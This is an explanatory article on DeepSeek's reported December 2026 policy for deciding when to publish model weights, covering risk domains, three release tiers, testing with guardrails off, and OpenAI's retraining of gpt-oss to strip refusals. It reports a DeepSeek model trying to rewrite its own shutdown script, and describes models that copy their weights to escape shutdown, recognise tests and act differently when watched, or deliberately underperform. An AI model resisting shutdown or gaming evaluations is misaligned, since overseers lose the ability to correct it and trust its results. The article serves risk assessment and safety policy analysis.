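# DeepSeek's conditions for releasing model weights: the systemic risk policy of December 2026

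## DeepSeek, open weights and the policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It trains large language models, which read and write text, and lets anyone download and run the finished models. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page document on its website, the "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" (the policy). The policy sets out when DeepSeek may offer a new model for public download and when it must hold the model back. A day later a Chinese news site reported that the document had disappeared from the website. It is therefore uncertain whether DeepSeek applies the policy today, and the text is reliable evidence only of what the company stated on the day of publication.

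### The company and its models

On a page about its training methods, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team that explores AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's) while "adhering to an open-source approach". That approach became famous in January 2025, when the company released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under the MIT licence. This licence, one of the most permissive in software, lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material, with little more required than including the licence text. DeepSeek still publishes weights mostly on those terms, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and also runs the models for people who don't want to run them themselves.

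DeepSeek's current generation of models is V4. It is easier to say how widely it is used relative to other models than how capable it is. In June, *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) reported that American companies were moving to DeepSeek as the bills for American AI mounted. Yicai, the business outlet that published Liu's (刘) *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), reported in a headline of 23 November that DeepSeek had led the usage rankings for five weeks. A week later, another Yicai headline put weekly calls to Chinese models at nine times those to foreign ones. None of this is good evidence of ability, since a cheap model can attract traffic away from a better but more expensive one. The policy's rules depend on a model's ability in a few dangerous subjects.

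### Weights, hosted services and guardrails

A language model is essentially a very large formula. It turns a text into numbers, combines them with other numbers, called weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions become good, so the weights contain everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly small amount of code needed to run these calculations has the model.

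In an open-weight release, the developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece, describes such models as making "the inner workings of the technology public". That slightly overstates their openness, since billions of numbers can be public without being easy to understand, and a developer can publish them while keeping the training data private. More important here, the piece also says that developers can download the models and customise them.

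In a hosted service, the weights stay on DeepSeek's servers. People send questions through the website or app, customers' software sends them through the API (application programming interface, a channel for programs), and only the answers come back. DeepSeek can therefore block a request for malicious software before it reaches the model, check the answer before the user sees it, and close abusive accounts. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the company can have a repaired model running the next day for every user, and users cannot opt out of the repair.

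The filters and monitors are guardrails, which are separate programs around the model, so a file of weights does not include them. Most of the policy is based on this fact. DeepSeek could publish its filters too, but a downloader who meant harm would not switch them on. Guardrails can make a large difference. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

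Downloaded weights include some protection, because developers train models to refuse certain requests and that training is in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and doing so on the wrong examples can undo the refusals.

DeepSeek also has no way to take a release back. It can delete the files from its own pages, but copies on other people's machines will keep working without any connection to the company, and the MIT licence lets people pass them on. If a researcher discovered a year after release that a model gives real help with a weapon, DeepSeek could repair the hosted version, but for downloaded copies it could only publish a warning and a better model and hope that people switched. Liu gives the company's position that its control over later use weakens once the weights are out.

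For these reasons, DeepSeek treats approval for the hosted service and approval for download as separate decisions in the policy. A candidate for open-weight release must also be tested with the external guardrails switched off, as a downloader would run it.

### The four risk domains

National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reproduces a passage in which DeepSeek says more and more research finds that the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause systemic consequences. DeepSeek calls this "systemic risk" or "frontier risk". IT Home's (IT之家) *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy attributes the risk to a model's high-impact "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends. This definition excludes most common complaints about chatbots, such as wrong answers and copied text. The policy covers four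 areas, which DeepSeek calls risk domains.

The cyberattack risk concerns a model's capacity for large-scale attacks. According to Liu, DeepSeek worries that AI makes such attacks much easier for people with bad intentions. For example, a criminal with no technical training might use a model to find the same flaw in several hundred hospitals' computer systems and exploit it in all of them overnight.

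Chemical and biological risk is the chance that a model makes chemical or biological weapons more accessible. Guancha's (观察者网) *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) lists the stages that DeepSeek counts: design, development, acquisition, release, spread and use. The list is broad enough that a model that could not invent a new toxin would still be a concern if it helped a novice overcome the failures that usually stop attempts to produce a known one.

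Harmful manipulation means persuasion or deception that influences large numbers of people, or decision-makers whose choices have major consequences. The definition covers sending millions of voters personalised false messages during an election. It also covers intelligence that a model forges for one head of government during a border crisis, even though this would deceive very few people.

Zhao's (赵) *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), in the Beijing News, gives the fullest definition of loss of control, which is when humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's definition includes self-replication and self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the creation or improvement of other AI systems without human direction. For example, a model might copy its own weights to a rented server before its operators can switch it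 off.

In this last domain, open release changes who has to control the model. DeepSeek would have to steer a hosted model and shut it down if necessary, but once the weights are downloaded, that job falls to thousands of strangers, some of them careless and a few perhaps curious to see what the model does without control.

Liu reports that DeepSeek's view of risk covers a model's ability, its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which it runs, and that the company separates a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is sensible, but it is less reassuring for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the tendencies and choose the resources and setting. Ability is the only one of the four factors that DeepSeek can measure before release with some confidence that it will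 not shrink afterwards, and even ability can grow with further training.

### Publication and reported removal

DeepSeek published the document on the evening of Thursday 3 December in the Transparency Center on its website. National Business Daily reported it at 21:43 Beijing time, and IT Home followed four minutes later. Shortly before midnight the technology outlet Zhidongxi published the most detailed account, Cheng's (程) *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), whose title means roughly "DeepSeek has rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open". The article includes the address of the original PDF on DeepSeek's file server, and TechNode's English summary, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), links to the same file.

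Publishing a policy on systemic risk was a change for DeepSeek. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and date were not public, and reporters could not get a comment. Sarah Sun, director of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, contrasted this discretion with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk reports, partly to help them raise money.

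DeepSeek took the policy off its website less than a day after publishing it, according to Guancha, the only outlet to report the removal. Guancha's article appeared at 17:30 on Friday 4 December, with side-by-side pictures of the Transparency Center from that day and the day before. Its journalists worked from copies of the policy saved by social-media users. Most other coverage came out earlier, so little can be inferred from its not mentioning a removal. But ChinaTechNews published a long article more than a day after Guancha's that described the policy as DeepSeek's rules and did not mention a withdrawal.

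DeepSeek's reason for removing the page is unknown. It may have wanted to correct a mistake, or it may have changed its mind about the contents, and outsiders can't tell which. The removal is also limited evidence about the rules themselves because, as Zhao explains, the document was a public summary of a framework that DeepSeek uses internally. The company could withdraw the summary and keep following the framework, or leave the summary up and ignore the framework.

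### The policy's case for open weights

DeepSeek began the policy with a defence of open weights, which Cheng reproduces nearly point by point. DeepSeek argued that releasing weights speeds up academic research and drives economic innovation, and that it improves transparency because outsiders can examine and verify how a model behaves. Organisations that run a model on their own machines also keep their data under local control, according to the policy. DeepSeek also argued that open models come with defences that users can adapt, which complements closed systems and reduces dependence on any single point of failure or, in Guancha's wording, any single service provider.

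The research argument for releasing weights is strong. A scientist using a hosted service sees only questions and answers, but one who has the weights can watch the calculation in between, change one part of it and see what breaks. Outside testers who download the model can repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same version, whereas a company may replace its hosted version at any time. They can also test the model without guardrails, as a malicious user would run it.

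The economic argument is harder to separate from price. Hale's American firms wanted cheaper AI, which a cheap hosted service would have given many of them. A download also gives them permission to alter the model and the assurance that no supplier can later raise the price or close the service. The Straits Times warns that the loss of Chinese open models could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions around the world, which suggests how much has come to depend on these advantages.

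The case for local control of data is easier to make. A hospital or law firm that may not send its files to another company's servers can still use a model that runs in its own building, and ChinaTechNews says this is the main thing at stake for users outside China. The point about single providers depends on how many developers publish weights, and several currently do. TechNode reported on 4 December, the day after the policy appeared, that Alibaba had released a new open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

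DeepSeek also argues that open weights improve safety, because defenders of computer networks can run an open model on their own systems and volunteers can build protective tools on top of it. This is plausible, but it holds only where defenders gain more from a model than attackers do, which will differ between domains. If a model finds software flaws, a bank can use it to repair its own software before attackers can exploit the flaws. It is much less clear how defenders could get a similar benefit from a model that helps people make nerve agents.

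DeepSeek cannot switch off a model that someone has downloaded, so a hospital can rely on its copy, but a criminal can also keep using one. Some benefits of open weights depend more than others on having the newest and strongest model. Last year's model protects privacy just as well, if it is good enough for the work. But research on the most advanced systems, and defence against attackers who use them, would suffer immediately if DeepSeek withheld its best weights.

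### A retreat from openness, or a boundary around it

Guancha reported that the document immediately prompted discussion about whether DeepSeek would stop publishing weights, and that quite a few developers feared it would. They had some reason to worry, because in October the Chinese government had surprised the industry by proposing export controls on AI. The Straits Times published the view that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the flow of open models, though it was not doing so. Nothing connects that proposal to DeepSeek's policy, but either could cause developers in other countries to lose access.

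The argument that the policy is a retreat rests on its rule for L3, the highest of three tiers, which covers models that match or exceed the world's leading ones in a risk domain. DeepSeek wrote that it would not publish the weights of these models unless its analysis found a recorded margin of safety. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) shortens this in its accompanying description to a rule that such models "in principle" may not be opened. ChinaTechNews adds that, for foreign users, DeepSeek's best models could as a result become available only as a hosted service, leaving people who run their own copies with older or weaker ones.

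Guancha itself, by contrast, reads the policy as a safety boundary, not just a tightening. It points to the opening, where DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Zhao quotes the policy's aim of managing the risks of open-weight release while preserving its value, without treating openness itself as a risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and TechNode also report the commitment to open weights. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are also looking for ways to keep publishing their models. Both companies have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

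Both camps read the wording correctly, since "no, unless" and "yes, if" can describe the same rule. Phoenix's "in principle" changes the emphasis more than the content. The camps disagree about how often DeepSeek's models will reach the top tier and how hard the exception will be to meet. The strictest rule does not apply while DeepSeek's models trail the leaders in every domain, but it could apply to each new flagship if they catch up, as the company presumably wants.

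Based on the text alone, the boundary reading is better, since a company that meant to give up open weights would hardly need a procedure for approving them. But the worried developers are right that something changed, because DeepSeek had for the first time put in writing when it would not open a model, according to the title of Guancha's article.

Liu questions whether a company will keep rules it wrote for itself when they conflict with its commercial interests, a doubt that applies to either reading. DeepSeek's interests could lead it to release too much or too little. Open release won it much of its following, which gives it a reason to publish a model it ought to hold back. But a hosted service brings in money, unlike a free download, so DeepSeek also has a reason to hold back a model it could safely publish and claim it did so for safety. Outsiders would find it hard to tell either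 kind of decision from an honest one because, as ChinaTechNews notes, DeepSeek did not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for top-tier models.

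## How a model is tested before release

Under the policy, DeepSeek tests a model before deciding whether to release it. It assesses online access and downloads separately, so a model cleared for its website and API does not automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews points out.

### One model, two assessments

Guardrails protect only the hosted version. Suppose a new model writes working attack code for one in five requests presented as security exercises. On DeepSeek's servers, a filter might stop nearly all of those answers, and staff could close the accounts of people who kept trying. DeepSeek could then reasonably approve the hosted service. If it released the weights, anyone could run the model without these guardrails, and it would still answer one in five such requests.

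The hosted service needs its own assessment, even if the weights are safe to publish. DeepSeek may connect the hosted version to tools such as web search. It also reaches more people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Using a website requires neither that computing power nor that expertise, so the hosted service is open to many people who could not run a large model themselves.

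Tse and colleagues think it is often more useful to ask which release channel suits a model than whether to release it at all. They give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

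In each risk domain, according to Zhao, DeepSeek's evaluators first establish what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Press accounts of the policy do not name DeepSeek's capability tests, but some tests are common among developers. In cybersecurity, developers set capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In biology, they may give the model a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and ask what went wrong. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better tools, a different prompt or more attempts might have produced a success.

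Propensity is what the model tends to do with an ability. DeepSeek's example, in Liu's account, is the difference between being able to deceive and being inclined to. To measure the ability, an evaluator might tell the model to play a salesman hiding a fault in a car, and count how many buyers it fools. To measure the inclination, the evaluator would give the model a task that doesn't call for deception but where a lie would help, such as reporting on a program it failed to repair, and count how often it claims success. A model could be good at deceiving buyers in the first test and still report its failures truthfully in the second.

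This distinction keeps the policy workable, because a ban on the ability to deceive could rule out most good models. A model that understands what people believe, and how they come to believe it, can probably mislead them. The distinction helps less with cyberattacks and weapons, where the harmful intention usually comes from the user and the model's propensity is mostly its readiness to go along with a request.

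The two assessments differ most on safeguards. The model has the same underlying abilities whether it is hosted or downloaded, but for the hosted service DeepSeek can count filters, monitoring and account closures as safeguards. For a download, it can count little beyond what training has built into the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

A propensity result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might recognize a test from a company's implausible name, or from a password left exactly where a dishonest assistant would look for it.

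If a model recognised 80% of test scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, but lied in 10% of the scenarios it mistook for real work, evaluators would record lies in 2% of all scenarios. Once the model was in use and all its work was real, the rate would be 10%. Running ten times as many test scenarios would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

This can happen even if the model isn't plotting anything. If developers train it on scenarios that resemble their tests, it may learn to behave well in that kind of scenario but not in general. Tests could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a situation for an exercise may do things it would avoid if the consequences were real. So if evaluators find that a model recognises their tests, they know that the propensity figure is unreliable, but not necessarily whether it is too high or too low.

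Test awareness distorts capability results less. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly to hide an ability, but that knowledge won't enable it to solve a hard problem unless it finds a way to cheat. When a model breaks into the practice program, evaluators learn that it is able to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

One partial remedy for test awareness is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may contain signs of it. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose in the model card, the document published with a model, whether their safety monitoring covers the whole chain of reasoning or only the final output. They also want developers to state what risk the monitoring leaves unaddressed. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention test awareness, so it is unclear whether the company allows for it when interpreting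 propensity results.

### The guardrail-free test

For a model that DeepSeek plans to offer for download, evaluators repeat the tests in all four risk domains with the guardrails off. This reveals whether the hosted version refuses to help with an attack only because a filter intercepts the request.

Guancha, Zhao, Liu and TechNode all report that every candidate for open-weight release must take the test. Cheng mentions it only among the conditions for L2, the middle of the three tiers. DeepSeek most likely included the requirement both as a general rule and as a condition for L2, since ChinaTechNews reports it in both places. If Cheng's list were complete, DeepSeek could publish a weaker L1 model without testing it in the form that people would download.

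According to Guancha, DeepSeek also repeats its assessments at key stages, including training, deployment and major version updates, and monitors safety performance continuously. If a safety metric is lower than expected or fluctuates abnormally, staff trace the cause and may adjust the training data, training strategy or detection methods. Assessment during training is especially valuable for open-weight models because DeepSeek can still change the model before anyone else has a copy.

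Much depends on which updates count as major. Tse and colleagues propose a more specific rule, under which developers retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use or release method. A modest update that taught a model to operate a computer's command line would then require new cybersecurity tests, even if the version number barely changed. Publishing the weights of a model that had been running as a hosted service for six months would also require them. DeepSeek assesses hosted services and published weights separately, which should cover the second case. Whether its policy covers the first depends on whether the company considers such an update major.

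### What retraining can change

The guardrail-free test gives a fair picture of a downloaded model on the day of release, but it is a poorer guide to what the model may become after users modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) points out that, besides undoing refusals, a malicious user can train the model further for a harmful purpose or remove code meant to prevent harm.

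Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. In other work they cite, the safety-trained model itself generated the examples when prompted. Retraining on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A firm that retrains a model on its own customer-service records might weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

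Most criminals could not retrain a large model, but one capable team can remove its refusals and upload the altered weights for others to download and run. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the whole range of variants that people might make from a model. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between an intact model and one stripped of its safeguards widens as models get larger. If that holds for DeepSeek's models, testing the intact version will be least informative for the largest ones.

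Refusals also make the guardrail-free test harder to interpret. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons gets no marks for it, even if it could answer correctly. Unless the evaluators get around the refusals, they may mistake them for low ability, and further training can remove refusals.

### OpenAI's test of a deliberately retrained model

OpenAI tried to measure this hidden ability in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. They argued that refusal rates describe the released version, while a determined attacker may use a different one, so they made the attacker's version themselves.

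The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI normally uses this method to improve its products, but here the researchers first used it to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general tests.

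They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with access to a command line and the web, after blocking sites that contained the solutions. They compared the results with those of o3, which was available only as a hosted model, and of open models from three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's R1-0528.

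The biology training made a large difference on some tests. One set of questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored above the baseline for human experts. Testing only the public version would have missed this ability. However, the retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

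The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. This comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing.

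The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, no model completed any task without hints. None of the other training and sampling methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either subject. OpenAI then published the weights. It was judging its own product and wanted to release it, but it described the method in enough detail for others to criticise.

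Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have found gpt-oss's full abilities, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not retrain the rival models, which makes the rivals look weaker than they could be and so probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already obtain.

The reassuring result applies to one model from August 2025 and should not be assumed to hold for a stronger one. The cybersecurity result is probably the most out of date. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and stopping too early. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so the same training could well be more effective on one of them.

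The method remains more useful, and a developer may not need OpenAI's budget to apply some of it. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the web browser, so a company could learn a good deal from those two steps before paying for the specialist training.

### Whether DeepSeek has to run such a test

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues cited OpenAI's study as an example of how to estimate the risk added by tampering. They ran no new experiment, but they drew on the approach to recommend that developers treat tests of worst-case ability under hostile retraining as "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. They think the tests should include other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model.

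It is uncertain whether DeepSeek's policy requires testing a model after hostile retraining. Guancha, Cheng, Zhao, Liu, TechNode, Phoenix and ChinaTechNews do not mention such a test. Cheng's account is detailed enough that it would probably have included one, but journalists summarising 12 pages could have treated it as part of the guardrail-free test. Hostile retraining differs from switching off a filter because it changes the model's weights.

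DeepSeek probably knew of the recommendation. The policy's list of the benefits of open weights, as Cheng reproduces it, follows a sentence in Tse and colleagues' summary almost phrase by phrase, including the point about "any single point of failure". If DeepSeek left out the retraining test, cost may have been a reason, or the company may have wanted to keep the choice of methods in its internal framework.

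The reported rules give DeepSeek grounds to test whether a model's safeguards can be removed. Its evaluators have to judge whether the safeguards available in a release channel reduce the risk enough, and for downloaded weights the main safeguard is the model's own training. According to Cheng, for L2 models DeepSeek prioritizes measures that remain effective after release, and it could hardly identify those measures without trying to remove them.

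## How a model is placed in tier L1, L2 or L3

After testing a model, DeepSeek compares the results with those of existing models and places the new model in one of three tiers in each risk domain. A higher tier brings more conditions for publishing the weights. The score that separates one tier from the next changes as rivals release new models, so an unchanged model can move from the strictest tier to the most lenient over time.

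### The reference sets and the tiers

DeepSeek uses two groups of models for comparison. According to Zhao, one consists of the strongest open models that the public can currently download, and the other of the world's leading models with controlled interfaces, such as an API. The policy's names for them are the open-weight reference set and the frontier reference set. In each of the four domains, as Cheng reports the rule, a model's tier depends on where it stands against the two sets:

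- L1: below the strongest model in the open-weight reference set.
- L2: at or above that model, but below the frontier reference set.
- L3: at or above the frontier reference set.

A tie puts a model in the higher tier.

The line between L1 and L2 is clearer than the line between L2 and L3. Cheng ties the lower line to the strongest open-weight model, but ties the upper one only to the frontier set. Suppose three frontier models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of hacking ability and a new model scores 75. The new model is in L3 if that tier begins at the weakest frontier model, but in L2 if it begins at the strongest. Frontier models could easily differ by that much in a single domain, so the choice of starting point could decide whether DeepSeek's next flagship faces the strictest rule.

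### What each tier requires

L1 is the least restrictive tier. Once an L1 model has passed what Liu calls the applicable safety assessments, DeepSeek may run it as a hosted service and publish its weights. The press accounts mention neither red-line analysis nor committee approval for this tier.

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which compares the risk left after safety measures with outcomes the company has said must not occur. Cheng lists three more conditions:

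- DeepSeek must strictly apply the policy's safety measures, giving priority to those that still work after release.
- If it plans to publish the weights, it must complete the guardrail-free test and consider a staged release.
- Its AI ethics committee must explicitly approve.

A staged release widens access step by step, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek only has to consider a staged release, so it could decide against one and still meet the condition.

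An L3 model also needs a red-line analysis. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a margin between the remaining risk and the red line and the company records that margin internally. Zhao and Liu say that committee approval applies to L2 and above, so L3 models need it too. Cheng lists the other L2 conditions only under L2, but DeepSeek probably meant each tier to add to the requirements of the tier below, since otherwise the most capable models could skip those conditions.

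The two upper tiers therefore differ mainly in their default. In L2, DeepSeek must analyse the risk and may then approve the release. In L3, it may not release the weights until the analysis has shown enough room for error. This ban covers only the weights, so DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service.

### Capability, risk or benchmark scores

Journalists who described the policy disagree about what DeepSeek compares. Liu writes that an L1 model is less capable in the relevant domain than the strongest open-weight model. TechNode and Phoenix also describe the top tier in terms of capability. So does Yicai Global, but its article is an English version of Liu's and adds little independent evidence. Guancha refers to performance on relevant benchmark tests. Cheng writes that an L1 model has lower risk.

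Guancha's version is easy to reconcile with Liu's, since benchmarks are the usual way to measure capability. Cheng's is harder to reconcile, because equally capable models can pose different risks. If two models are equally good at breaking into computers, but one needs a rack of expensive chips and the other runs on a gaming laptop, the laptop model is riskier to publish because far more criminals could run it. A comparison of risk might therefore put the laptop model in a higher tier.

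DeepSeek probably compares its models with the reference models on capability rather than risk. According to Cheng, DeepSeek sets thresholds first, then estimates risk by combining test results with a model of how harm could occur. To compare risks when setting thresholds, it would already need those estimates for both its own models and the reference models. This is uncertain because Cheng's account is otherwise the most detailed, and "risk" could be DeepSeek's word.

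### Why each domain has its own tier

Zhao reports that DeepSeek does not use a model's overall ranking to set its tier. According to ChinaTechNews, this is because a model could trail the frontier on average and still be among the most dangerous in one domain. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Higher scores mean greater ability to cause harm, and for simplicity, the frontier set has one score per domain.

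| Domain | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risk | 55 | 70 | 57 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 36 | L1 |
| Average | 54.75 | 69.25 | 53.75 | (not used) |

If DeepSeek used the average, the new model would fall just below the open-weight level, and the company could publish it as an L1 model. Anyone could then download a model that is better at hacking than any available through a hosted service. Its weakness at persuasion would not reduce the harm if someone used it to attack a hospital's computers.

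Under the policy, the cyberattack result alone triggers the strictest condition. ChinaTechNews reports that the L3 rule applies to a model that reaches the frontier in any domain. The rule could hardly work otherwise, because a model's weights come as a single file and DeepSeek cannot withhold only the part that attacks networks. It could try to train the hacking ability out of the model, and Phoenix lists removing dangerous capabilities among DeepSeek's options when the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the cyberattack score fell from 82 to 75, the model would be in L2.

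Even when domains are scored separately, an average can hide a dangerous ability, because each domain contains several abilities. Chemistry and biology share a domain, for example. If a model were better than any open model at planning the synthesis of a nerve agent but poor at everything to do with viruses, a combined score might put it in L1. The press accounts do not cover how DeepSeek combines results within a domain. The safest method would be to compare models on each dangerous ability and use the most dangerous result.

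### How the same model can fall to L1

Suppose DeepSeek keeps the example model's weights on its servers instead of publishing them. Six months later, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 88 on cyberattack and 65 on chemical and biological risk. The best hosted models have also improved, to 93 and 78.

DeepSeek's model still scores 82 and 57, but it is now in L1 in all four domains because the strongest downloadable model scores higher on both. If DeepSeek classifies its model again, it can publish it after the ordinary assessment, although the model would help an attacker as much as it would have six months earlier.

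If the hosted models have not improved, the tier is less clear. At 82, DeepSeek's model would fall in L1 because it is below the strongest open-weight model, but also in L3 because it is above the old frontier score of 80. The reported definitions assume that hosted models are ahead of downloadable ones. They do not settle which tier applies when an open model takes the lead in a domain, which open-weight developers are trying to achieve.

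### The marginal-risk argument

Under this rule, a rival's decision could make DeepSeek's model acceptable to publish. The best defence of the rule is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible.

One premise of the argument is that a developer should judge a release by the difference it makes. If an attack would happen with or without the new model, withholding the model does not prevent it. Another premise is that published weights stay available, because nobody can recall the copies. An attacker in the example can therefore use the rival's model whatever DeepSeek decides.

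The argument also depends on the assumption that attackers choose the best tool they can get. Someone who can download a model that scores 88 gains little from one that scores 82. Finally, withholding weights gives up the benefits of an open release, so DeepSeek should publish if doing so adds almost no danger.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this approach its best-known defence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone assessing open models should measure how much risk these models add beyond that of existing technology, such as web search. They found that research at the time was insufficient to do this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Their method also considers existing defences and how easily defenders could respond to a new threat. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared its retrained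 gpt-oss with open models that attackers could already download.

The weakest premise is that attackers choose the best tool. The strongest model may be too large for most people to run, or its licence may deter companies from hosting it. A slightly weaker model that is cheap, small and easy to retrain could give many more people access to a dangerous ability. A good marginal-risk analysis would include this added risk, which would not show up in a comparison of capability scores.

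The argument also supports the L1 line much better than the L3 line, because a downloadable rival is a substitute for DeepSeek's weights and a hosted rival often isn't. If OpenAI's filters stop a criminal from using a model that scores 80, a downloadable model that scores 75 could greatly increase what the criminal can do. DeepSeek's rules partly account for this by requiring a red-line analysis for an L2 model even though stronger hosted models exist.

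There is still a case for extra caution with a model that is more capable than any other. When a hosted model has been in use for a year, its developer has seen how people try to misuse it, and defenders have had time to prepare. Nobody has that experience with a frontier model, so an estimate of its risk is more likely to be wrong.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

DeepSeek's tier boundaries are relative thresholds because they depend on what other models can do. An absolute threshold is an ability or level of harm that stays fixed whatever competitors release. For example, a developer could decide never to publish a model that can guide an untrained person through making a known nerve agent.

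Other companies have mostly used absolute thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists thresholds at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers takes a similar approach, requiring signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025).

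The EU's AI Act also uses a relative standard, but to decide which companies have extra duties. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The people drafting the code's safety chapter therefore expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. DeepSeek's comparison goes further, because an L1 result largely decides that a model's weights may be released.

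Relative thresholds are much easier to apply than absolute ones. Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test means that a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss had mixed results against human experts, so it is hard to say whether it had crossed an absolute threshold. The researchers could find out whether it was better than another model just by giving both the same tests. Even if a test is too easy, the comparison may still be informative because both models took the same test.

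The policy combines relative and absolute thresholds. The tiers determine how closely DeepSeek examines a release, and for L2 and L3 the red lines then set a limit that is meant to stay the same whatever competitors do. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so people could still disagree about whether a model crosses a red line. The objections to relative thresholds matter most for L1 models, which may be published without anyone comparing them with a red line.

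### When competitors raise the threshold

The most serious objection is that the L1 line rises with every stronger open release. Published weights remain in circulation, so nothing naturally lowers the line again. If one developer has no safety policy and publishes whatever it trains, its best model sets the line for DeepSeek and every other company with a similar rule. One company's careless release could therefore turn a model that everyone would have considered too dangerous in 2026 into an ordinary L1 release in 2027.

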